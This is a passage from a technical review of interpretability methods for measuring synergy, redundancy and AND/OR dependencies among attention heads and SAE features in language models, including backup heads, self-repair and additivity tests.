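A maximum is more sensitive to noise than an average. Suppose two of ten heads do not interact, and each of the 1,024 scores has an independent error of standard deviation σ. The pair has 256 second differences, each with a standard deviation of 2σ. The largest will be about 5.6σ on average, so S and R would both be about 5.6σ even though the heads do not interact. The Banzhaf interaction index, which averages the second differences, would have a standard error of only 0.125σ.

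Noise is probably not the main problem in the ten-head experiment, because every coalition used the same prompts and much of the error cancels. The redundancy of 0.000 for duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads supports this, since frequent random errors would have made some second differences negative. Aghilar and colleagues prove that if every score is within ε of its true value, a component's R and S are each within 4ε of their true values. This guarantee applies only when scores are available for all the relevant contexts.

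With 26 heads, a search will usually cover only some of the coalitions. Missed contexts can make the smallest gain look too high and the largest too low. This seems to have happened with head 9.6, whose smallest gain was −1.214 in the ten-head experiment. Every context from that experiment is also possible with 26 heads, so its smallest gain should have stayed the same or fallen, but the reported value rose to −1.061. Different prompts could explain some of the change, but the search probably missed the contexts where the head's gain was lowest.

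Even an exact extreme may rest on one unusual combination of ablations. If a pair had a second difference of 0.383 in one context and 0 in the other 255, its S would be 0.383, the same as if the difference were 0.383 in every context, but its Banzhaf index would be only 0.0015. Reporting how many contexts have each sign, and which context produced the extreme, would distinguish the two cases. An experimenter could also find the extreme context on half of the prompts and remeasure the second difference there on the other half, which would remove the bias from picking the largest noisy value.

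The method's main purpose is to separate synergy from redundancy, but tests with known answers raise further doubts about its redundancy scores. Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on eight features that included one redundant pair, one synergistic pair and one synergistic triple. Their pair scores had a correlation of 0.912 with the true structure for synergy, but only 0.261 for redundancy. For single features, the correlations were 0.978 for the unique part and 0.185 for the redundant part.

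Another test compares the total size of U, S and R with the size of a signed pair score. For trained XOR networks, the average ratio was 411.88 for Faith-Shap and 411.14 for the Shapley interaction index. The theorem gives 0 for one index and ±1/4 for the other, so the ratios would be expected to differ greatly. The exact XOR values give a ratio of 2 for both, so the ratios in the hundreds must come from pair scores close to 0. Averaging over inputs may be the cause, since +1/4 and −1/4 cancel. The ratio compares sizes and does not test whether a score can separate synergy from redundancy.

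Squared error can also make two features look redundant when their effects on the prediction are additive. Suppose a prediction is off by 2 with both features masked, and revealing either feature moves it 1 closer to the target. Revealing one and then the other lowers the squared error from 4 to 1 to 0, so the first feature revealed removes 3 and the second removes 1.

The choice of scale can also hide synergy. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) considers a noisy threshold model whose log-odds are additive in two on-off inputs, so the inputs never interact on that scale. Yet as the noise falls to zero, the model becomes an AND gate, the standard example of synergy, and one information-based measure of synergy rises from 0.04 to 0.50 bits.

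### Adding components in random order

Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, keep more of the variation between contexts by plotting it. They add features in many random orders and record how much each one reduces the error. For a pair of features, each order gives a point whose coordinates are the two features' contributions. The points form two clouds, one for orders where the first feature is added before the second and one for the reverse.

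If two features are substitutes, whichever comes first contributes and the other adds little, so one cloud is horizontal and the other vertical. If they are useful only together, the clouds swap directions. The L-score summarises this as

$$L = \frac{s_1 s_2 (h_1 - h_2)}{2}$$

where s is the share of a cloud's variance along its main axis and h is 1 for a horizontal cloud, 0 for a diagonal one and −1 for a vertical one. A score of +1 means redundancy and −1 means synergy, the reverse of the presence convention.

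In the toy model, A and B have an L-score of +1. With A first, the three orders give the points (0, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which lie on a horizontal line. With B first, the points lie on a vertical line. The score depends on the shape of the clouds, so doubling every effect would leave it unchanged. For two majority voters, both clouds contain the points (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The clouds have the same direction and the L-score is 0, as is the Shapley interaction index. The plot still distinguishes the voters from two components whose effects add, because the points for those components would all coincide.

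Shamail and McWhite tested the method on synthetic data, where it gave strongly negative scores for products and strongly positive scores for features derived from the same signal. For a product of three features, each pair scored about −0.7, so the pair scores detect the effect but do not show that it is three-way. A three-dimensional plot does show this, because the error falls substantially only when the last of the three features is added. One advantage of the method is that each random order provides a point for every pair. The plots seem more useful than the score.

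### Dividends from attention patterns

Dividends based on the entropy of attention patterns involve no ablation. To compute them, Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, records which tokens each head attends to most on 500 school maths problems, and takes the joint entropy H of these records as the value of a set of heads. For a pair, the Möbius formula gives

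$$H(ij) - H(i) - H(j) = -I(i;j)$$

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one head's record reveals about the other's. Bouchaffra reverses the sign, so the pair term is the mutual information itself and can never be negative. It measures shared information, so it cannot distinguish two heads that need each other from two that replace each other.

The reported values also seem to depend mainly on the number of examples. In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair of heads scores about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. With 500 problems, a pair gets this score if each head's record is different for every problem, because one head's record then identifies the problem and therefore the other head's record, even if the heads are unrelated. With 5,000 problems, the same heads could score up to 8.5. Bouchaffra interprets the uniform values as high redundancy, but they are equally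 consistent with too few examples.

The same effect can explain the triples, which were negative in every case computed. If three heads each have a different record for every problem, all their entropies are ln 500, and the triple's term is −ln 500 in Bouchaffra's convention. If one head has a lower entropy and the other two each have a different record for every problem, the triple's term is minus the first head's entropy. GPT-2's first layer fits this pattern. The triple of heads 0, 1 and 2 scores −5.403, and the lowest pair values, which involve the more predictable head 1, are about 5.4.

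Bouchaffra also ranked GPT-2's heads by each head's entropy plus half of its pair terms. Pruning the lowest-ranked 20% raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random pruning. With at most 12% of heads pruned, random choices sometimes did better. The ranking may be useful, but these results are weak evidence for the pair terms, because ranking by entropy alone gives the same order if each pair term is close to the lower of the two heads' entropies. Comparing the two rankings would show whether the pair terms add anything.

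Information measures can still help choose heads for ablation. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded the size of each head's output at every step of text generation. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step was available only from both together and how much was available from either one alone. They averaged these scores for each head and subtracted the second average from the first. In Gemma3-12B-IT, ablating the heads with the highest differences reduced accuracy the most, ablating random heads reduced it less, and ablating the heads with the lowest differences had the least effect. This links the score to the heads' importance but does not test joint effects. Testing the pair scores would require ablating the heads in each pair separately and together, then checking whether pairs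 with high scores also have positive second differences.

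## Finding AND and OR dependencies among attention heads

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and ablating every pair requires a separate set of runs for each one. Researchers therefore look for ways to detect dependencies between heads with less compute. Many start from three simple patterns named after logic gates.

### Three gates and their four scores

Suppose two heads, i and j, both feed the same later component and everything else stays fixed. Four scores then describe how they work together:

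| Gate | Neither intact | Only i | Only j | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR (either is enough) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive (each adds its own part) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the additive case an ADDER gate. They build all three gates in a toy one-layer transformer. In the AND and OR versions, two heads each write the number 1, and the next stage receives their sum x:

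$$\text{AND: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) \qquad \text{ADDER: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The heads do the same thing in the AND and OR versions, and only the next stage differs. The AND stage has a threshold that one head cannot pass alone, while the OR stage saturates after one head has written. The same two heads can therefore form an AND for one later component and an OR for another.

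### What noising and denoising find

Noising head i corrupts it while j stays clean, and denoising i restores it while j stays corrupted. For two heads that run in parallel, the effects are:

| Gate | Noising i: v(ij) − v(j) | Denoising i: v(i) − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| OR | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Additive | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Noising either head in an AND breaks it, so noising the heads one at a time finds both. Denoising either head alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted. In an OR, noising one head has no effect because the other still supplies the signal, while denoising either head restores the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). As with head 9.9, the noising effect minus the denoising effect is the second difference.

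A greedy search, which leaves each apparently unimportant head corrupted while testing the next, does slightly better on an OR. Corrupting i doesn't change the output, so the search leaves i corrupted. Corrupting j as well makes the output collapse, so the search keeps j. It finds only one of the two heads, whichever it tests second.

The two methods also rank real heads very differently. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads were in the top 26 by noising, but only one was by denoising. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15.

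Heads in series need more care, because denoising inserts an activation saved from the clean run, which, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, was computed from clean versions of all earlier components. In the three-head toy model, inserting C's saved output restores the full score because that output already contains the answer. The coalition of C alone scores 0 because C receives ablated inputs. Inserting A's saved output also restores the score if C still runs normally and depends on nothing else from the clean prompt. Denoising therefore finds all three heads, although in the coalition table neither A nor C raises the score without the other when B is off. Coalition analysis and patching can disagree about such a pair and both be correct.

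### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have a similar problem with defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies their examples to neural networks. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by this definition neither throw caused the damage. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, so it misses causes of this kind.

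In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. Mueller compares this with backup heads, which take over when a primary head is ablated. Both cases produce the same four scores as an OR. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to check whether the second head changes its behaviour when the first is ablated.

Mueller writes that simple ablation would reveal the primary component in preemption but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, ablating either component alone would have no effect. Real backups seem to be imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. Suppose a metric is 1 when the primary head is intact, 0.7 with only the backup, and 0 with neither. Ablating the primary lowers the metric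 by 0.3, ablating the backup changes nothing, and the second difference is 1 − 1 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7.

Preemption is also easier to search for, because an experimenter can ablate the components already found and see which others become important. With overdetermination, the experimenter has no known component to start from. Mueller recommends ablating components when they are active and activating them when they are not. In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each remains detectable.

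### Sorting edges into AND, OR and ADDER

Chen and colleagues classify edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another, by comparing a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit count as AND, edges only in the denoising circuit count as OR, and edges in both count as ADDER.

The gates also explain why two common goals for circuits conflict. A circuit is *faithful* if it can do the task alone, and *complete* if the rest of the model cannot do the task without it. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND, because removing that edge is enough to break the gate.

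Chen and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-2 small with three search methods:

- ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect.
- EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients while the other edges stay in place.
- Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by adjusting a mask on each one.

With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning can find one edge of an OR dependency. EAP finds neither, because whenever it evaluates one edge, the other is still active.

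The three tasks were IOI, choosing a later year after "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". For each method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found using both interventions, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits hurt the model's performance more, as expected if they included more OR edges, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits and varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found by Edge Pruning, two noising circuits differed on average by about 90 more edges than two combined circuits did.

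A further check removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in the model's output distribution. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one, removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one. The check is partly circular, since the sorting rule selects AND edges for large individual effects under noising and OR edges for small ones. The comparison between removing one and two edges is more informative because the rule did not use joint removals.

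Chen and colleagues compared the IOI gates found by ACDC with the known roles of the heads. OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND edges usually came from heads with different roles, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head that feed the same induction head. This makes sense if heads with the same role can replace each other and successive steps depend on each other. However, Chen and colleagues based this finding on one circuit diagram and did not compare it with chance. OR edges also tend to connect nearby layers, where heads with the same role are common. Aghilar and colleagues' pair scores support the pattern only partly, since pairs of name movers, which share a role, had more synergy than redundancy.

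### Thresholds and graded effects

The sorting rule requires a cutoff for which edges belong in each circuit. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and count as AND. Chen and colleagues found the best alignment when the two circuits had about the same number of edges, and adopted this as their criterion for the cutoff. But when two circuits are about the same size, each has about as many edges that the other lacks, so this criterion makes the numbers of AND and OR edges about equal regardless of the model.

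The classification still depends on the cutoff when the two sets are the same size. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, name mover 9.9 ranks first by denoising and 12th by noising. If we apply the same rule to heads, 9.9 counts as OR when we take the top 10 from each ranking and as ADDER when we take the top 20. Reporting the head's denoising and noising effects requires no cutoff and shows that the head matters in both settings, but much more when the rest of the model is corrupted.

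A cutoff on the model's answer can likewise make additive effects look like an OR. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, copying each subset's activations from a run on the first step alone. In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, copying all 12 switched the preferred answer to the intermediate one (Simba in this example) in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the switch alone.

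The underlying effects were close to additive, although this looks like overdetermination. A scaled sum of single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variance in the logit difference, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the detection threshold. Additive effects can still produce separate groups of neurons that are each sufficient to switch the answer. For example, if each of 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.5 logits and the lead is 1.8, any four neurons can switch the answer, so there are three separate sufficient groups. If the lead is 3.8, the switch takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. Yavuz found a similar pattern, with separate sufficient groups in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this dividing line after seeing some of the data, but additive effects would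 predict a difference in this direction.

### Gates that fit none of the three types

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. But turning on an input never lowers the output of gates built from AND, OR and positive sums, so they cannot produce XOR or a head that suppresses the answer. In a two-input XOR, noising or denoising either input raises the score by 1. A measure that ignores direction, such as the change in the output distribution, would put both edges in both the noising and denoising circuits and label them ADDER, although their second difference is −2.

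When three parallel heads work by majority vote, ablating or restoring them one at a time misses all three, because ablating one head leaves a majority and restoring one head does not create a majority.

In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the noising effect minus the denoising effect is positive for both induction heads and negative name movers, which are suppressing heads. For an induction head, this fits an AND gate, because the head helps only when the rest of the model is clean. A negative name mover is harmful in both settings, so the positive difference means only that it does less harm when the rest of the model is clean. The gate label does not distinguish these cases, but reporting both effects with their signs would.

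### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

In *self-repair*, other components change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for part of the damage. The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 are an early example in language models. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between the layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the *Hydra effect*.

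*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises later work by Rushing and Nanda, who traced part of self-repair to LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. When a component's contribution disappears, rescaling can enlarge the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda traced another part to a few late MLP neurons, and concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

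### Conditional Co-Ablation

Gong and colleagues use self-repair to search for backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, they start from a known set P of primary heads and ask which other heads become more important once P is gone. Let z_M be the model's logits when the set M is ablated. The score of a candidate head b is

$$\text{score}(b) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_P - z_{P \cup \{b\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{b\}}\big)$$

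The first term is the size of b's effect after P is removed, and the second is its size in the intact model. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. It is unaffected by any change that raises all logits equally, and it can be computed without the correct answer. A head that is equally important with and without P scores 0, and a backup should score above 0.

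Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to separate a backup from an irrelevant head. Their example has a primary path q, a backup b and an irrelevant head n, each with activation 1. The model adds the following amount to its logits in some direction w:

$$\big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w$$

When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 for any value of b, so ablating b has no effect and the derivative with respect to b is (1 − q)w = 0. Head n does not appear in the formula, so its ablation effect and derivative are also 0. Any score based only on a head's activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore be the same for b and n. When q = 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes the whole contribution, while ablating n still has no effect. The bracket is the polynomial for q OR b, so the proof describes an OR gate when one input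 masks the other's effect.

A second result connects the method to dividends. If m* stands for the dividends of the damage game, computed for every logit, then the change in b's effect is

$$\big(z_P - z_{P \cup \{b\}}\big) - \big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{b\}}\big) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq P} m^*(R \cup \{b\})$$

The effect of b with P removed is the sum of the dividends of every set made up of b and zero or more members of P. Subtracting b's effect in the intact model removes the term for b alone. With three primary heads, this leaves the dividends of three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The method measures their sum directly and needs 283 evaluations for 141 candidate heads, compared with 567 for measuring the pairs one by one.

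### Recovering the backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues took the three primary name movers as P and tested whether the score identified the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | Information used | AUC |
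|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* (gradients) | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Model without P | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with P | Intact model | 0.93 |
| Change in AtP* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the answer | Both | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two effects instead of their difference | Both | 0.984 |

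The score did far better than single ablation and AtP*, the best of the standard methods that score heads in the intact model. The table also shows that applying the same comparison of the two states to AtP* worked almost as well, so making that comparison matters more than the exact formula.

Co-activation ranks heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the primary heads across prompts, and it reaches 0.93 without ablating anything. Measuring how much each head attends to the correct name gives 0.96. The proof applies only to scores that use a head's own activation, derivative and ablation effect, so these results do not contradict it. But they are a reason for caution, because they show that an experimenter who knows what to look for can recognise the real backups in the intact model.

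Because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, the AUC can also be high even when the ranking has mistakes near the top. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were backups. Some of the backup labels may be doubtful too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with activations from other prompts instead of zeros. They found that ablating the primary name movers changed the effects of backup heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 by at most 0.02 logits, while the effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Of these four heads, only 10.2 behaved like one that takes over when the primary heads fail.

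The choice of P matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using these groups as P gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size is not enough to expose the backups. LayerNorm does not explain the result, since holding its scale fixed raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983.

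### Do the recovered heads repair the task?

Gong and colleagues tested whether the eight highest-scoring heads produce the repair by ablating the primary heads and then fixing the selected heads' outputs at their intact values, so that they could not respond to the ablation. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight labelled backups, 0.27 for random heads, and 1.97 for the heads chosen by co-activation. A larger drop does not mean a better match, because freezing heads can also disturb processes unrelated to the backups.

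They also measured *incompleteness*, the difference between how much the full model and the circuit lose when the primary heads are removed. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without the backups reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. The circuit with the labelled backups scored 0.30. Low incompleteness does not show that a circuit contains the right heads, because heads chosen only for their large effect after P was removed reduced it to 0.18, even though that method was much worse at finding backups.

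A third test removed P and the selected heads, then compared the resulting logit difference with that from removing P and the labelled backups. The average gap was 0.99 for Conditional Co-Ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for co-activation. Conditional Co-Ablation had the smallest gap, but its lead over random selection was modest.

### Other mechanisms and models

Evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues used four kinds of head in GPT-2 small as P, each with three prompt formats, and compared each candidate's score with the loss from freezing that candidate. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases, but its average was 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. In these tests, the score only weakly predicted how much repair an individual head provides.

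They also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters on repeated sequences of random tokens, a task that relies on induction heads. In each model they ablated the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that Conditional Co-Ablation scored highest. In all eight models, this did more damage than ablating the same four heads with ten random ones. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times that from random heads, but the figure for AtP*, which is computed only from the intact model, was 6.86. Conditional Co-Ablation beat AtP* in five of the eight models, in one case by less than 1%. Any head that matters for the task can do well on this test, including heads that were already important in the intact model, so the test cannot show that Conditional Co-Ablation finds backup heads better than other methods do.

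### What a sum over orders hides

A sum of dividends does not show which groups of heads interact. Suppose one backup head takes over when any of three primary heads is missing, and another takes over only when all three are missing. In the first case, the dividends are 1 for each pair that includes the backup, −1 for each triple that includes it, and 1 for the set of four, for a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. In the second case, the only dividend is 1 for the set of four, so the total is also 1.

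The terms can also cancel completely. A head that strengthens the effect of the remaining primary heads would matter when one or two of the three are missing. When all three are missing, it has none left to strengthen, so its effect could be the same as in the intact model and its score would be 0.

Removing the primary heads one at a time recovers some of this information. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating a labelled backup caused average damage of 0.046 logits in the intact model, and 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 with one, two and three primary heads removed. The backups therefore start to compensate before all three primary heads are removed. Ranking heads by their pair interactions alone gave an AUC of 0.927, so higher-order interactions added little for finding these backups.

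Squaring the logit changes also hides the direction of the effect. If a head's effect goes from −1 to +1, the head scores 0 despite the large interaction, because the effect has the same size in both states. Negative head 10.7 reverses in this way, from harmful to helpful, when the primary name movers are removed. The score works for finding heads whose influence grows, but a search for all strong interactions should use the size of the change in effect.

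### Dormant backups or standing counterweights?

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on after a failure. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the coupling is already present in the intact model and that ablation merely reveals it. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then moved these core neurons gradually from their normal activation (λ = 1) to their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of a later component r at each step:

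$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Most contributions followed a nearly straight line, whereas a component that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise sharply. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from 0, and 52 of these had a negative slope, so they contributed more as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these *counterweights*. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. That supports a gradual response, although other smooth curves might fit as well.

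In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' data also fit this account, even though they describe the backups as dormant. When they reduced the primary heads' outputs to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, the average damage from ablating a backup rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. The eight backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference was already 0.57 in the intact model, and it rose to 1.68 after the primary heads were removed.

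If the response is gradual, an OR gate is only a rough description. Zero, mean and resample ablation also change the primary component by different amounts on different prompts. Varying the ablation strength can show whether the response is gradual or abrupt, which a single full ablation cannot do.

Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit that each of four models uses to represent whether something is alive, then searching the rest of the model for a replacement. The new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour. The search used a gradient-based relative of EAP, which measures each edge with the others in place, so it could have missed two backups that each compensate when the other is removed. According to the paper, a backup might also be spread over many more edges than the search allowed.

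## Interactions among sparse features and the choice of basis

A transformer's architecture determines its attention heads, but its SAE features come from an autoencoder that researchers train separately. A different autoencoder would divide the same activation into different features. The choice of autoencoder therefore affects how strongly the features appear to interact, and sometimes whether they interact at all.

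### Why additive features can have non-additive effects

An SAE's decoder is linear, so the contributions of its active features add. Each feature contributes its activation times its direction, δ_i = z_i d_i. If the rest of the model were linear too, the features' effects on the score would also add. But a later threshold can turn two features that write along the same direction into an AND gate, as it did for two heads in the toy one-layer transformer. LayerNorm can also make features interact, because it rescales the whole residual stream.

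Ma and colleagues measured how far real models depart from additivity. As described earlier, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features for each prompt. They did this at one layer and one token position, so the activation for a coalition S is

$$h(S) = h_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i$$

where h₀ is everything else in the activation, including what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The full coalition therefore restores the model's original activation exactly. The value v(S) is the score when the model continues from h(S). They tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours: copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, IOI and comparing numbers.

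### The additivity residual

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues scored 384 random coalitions. They used 256 to fit a formula with terms for single features, or for singles and pairs, and the other 128 to test it. Their *SAE additivity residual* of order r is the share of variance that the best formula with terms for up to r features leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\sum_S \left(v(S) - \hat v_r(S)\right)^2}{\sum_S \left(v(S) - \bar v\right)^2}$$

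Here v̂_r is the best formula and v̄ is the average score. With uniformly random coalitions, SAR_r equals the combined Sobol share of all groups with more than r members. For the three-head toy model, SAR₁ is 4/15 and SAR₂ is 1/15, so pairs account for three quarters of the variance that single heads leave unexplained. The residual is a share of variance, so it has no sign.

At the main layer in each model, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 for IOI in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama, so single-feature effects explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance. These residuals are low partly because all 16 features are in the same layer and position. None of them can feed into another, whereas heads in a circuit often do.

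Adding pair terms still raised the mean rank correlation between predicted and measured scores on the test coalitions from 0.9782 to 0.9959. Ma and colleagues call this correlation rank fidelity. The test coalition they picked as best with the formula fell short of the true best score by 0.5% of the range on average, compared with 2.7% without pair terms. The extra coefficients alone do not explain the gain, because replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse rankings in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

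Pairs probably explain more than the reported residuals indicate. The pairwise formula has 137 coefficients fitted to only 256 coalitions, so much of its test error comes from imprecise coefficients. Increasing the number of fitting coalitions from 160 to 256 reduced the pairwise residual by a factor of 3.36. The standard formula for least-squares error, which treats the missing interactions as random noise, predicts a factor of 3.34. This error formula also implies that the true pairwise residual is a little under half the reported one. If pairs appear to account for 75% of what single features leave unexplained, the true figure would be about 88%.

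### Rotating the features

To test whether the choice of features matters, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same subspace and have the same sum, so the rest of the activation and the later layers are unchanged. The median SAR₁ was lower for the SAE features than for these rotations in all 18 settings, but by very different amounts:

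| Model and behaviour | SAE features | Rotations | Prompts with SAE below the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, number comparison | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, copying | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, number comparison | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

When coalitions are chosen uniformly at random, the rotations do not change the mean or covariance of the tested activations. The comparison is therefore fair in one important respect, because the rotations do not push the model further from normal on average.

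The result could mean that SAE features match units that the model uses, but a simpler explanation is that a few features may contribute much more than the rest. A single feature is either on or off, so the formula can treat any response to it as a single effect, however curved the response is. Splitting the same contribution between two players turns the curvature into an interaction. For example, if the score is x² and one feature supplies x = 1, the scores are 0 and 1 and there is no interaction. If two players supply 1/2 each, the scores are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, and the second difference is 1/2. Random rotations tend to spread large contributions over many players. A stricter test would compare SAE features with other coordinates whose contributions vary as much in size.

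### Depth and the number of features

Ma and colleagues tested copying, factual recall and IOI at different layers of the three models. From the earliest to the latest layer tested, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine cases, and the share of SAR₁ explained by pairs rose in all nine. In Mistral, the residual for copying fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. SAR₁ also fell in eight of nine cases for the rotations, so part of the trend is probably due to there being fewer layers left to make the response nonlinear. The SAE features had lower residuals than the rotations at every layer tested.

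The low residuals in the main experiment therefore depend on the layer. At the earliest sampled layers, single features left 11% to 28% of the variance unexplained on these three behaviours. Later layers do not always have lower residuals. For copying in Llama, the residual was 0.200 at layer 8, 0.045 at layer 21 (the layer used in the main experiment) and 0.256 at layer 27.

The residual also depends on the number of features. In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the number from 6 to 20 raised the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for number comparison and from 0.055 to 0.069 for IOI. A residual is specific to a set of features and a task, so it is not a fixed property of the SAE.

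### Combining steering directions

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations. For each combination, they measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. Single effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39% and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

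The improvement was uneven across subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry, but it fell in four of the 14 subjects, including law, where it went from 0.506 to 0.416. Each subject had only 100 questions, so a few changed answers could noticeably alter its scores.

This experiment differs from the removal experiments in several ways that could each increase interactions. Directions in early layers can change how the model responds to directions in later layers. Using accuracy as the score can also make additive effects look like interactions. Repeating the test with the correct answer's logit as the score would show how much of the difference comes from the metric.

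### Feature ablations in a single-cell model

Researchers have also ablated features in different layers of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data from about 100 million cells, in which each token is a gene. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated SAE features separately and together and measured the change in other SAE features in the final layer. The *redundancy ratio* for two features is

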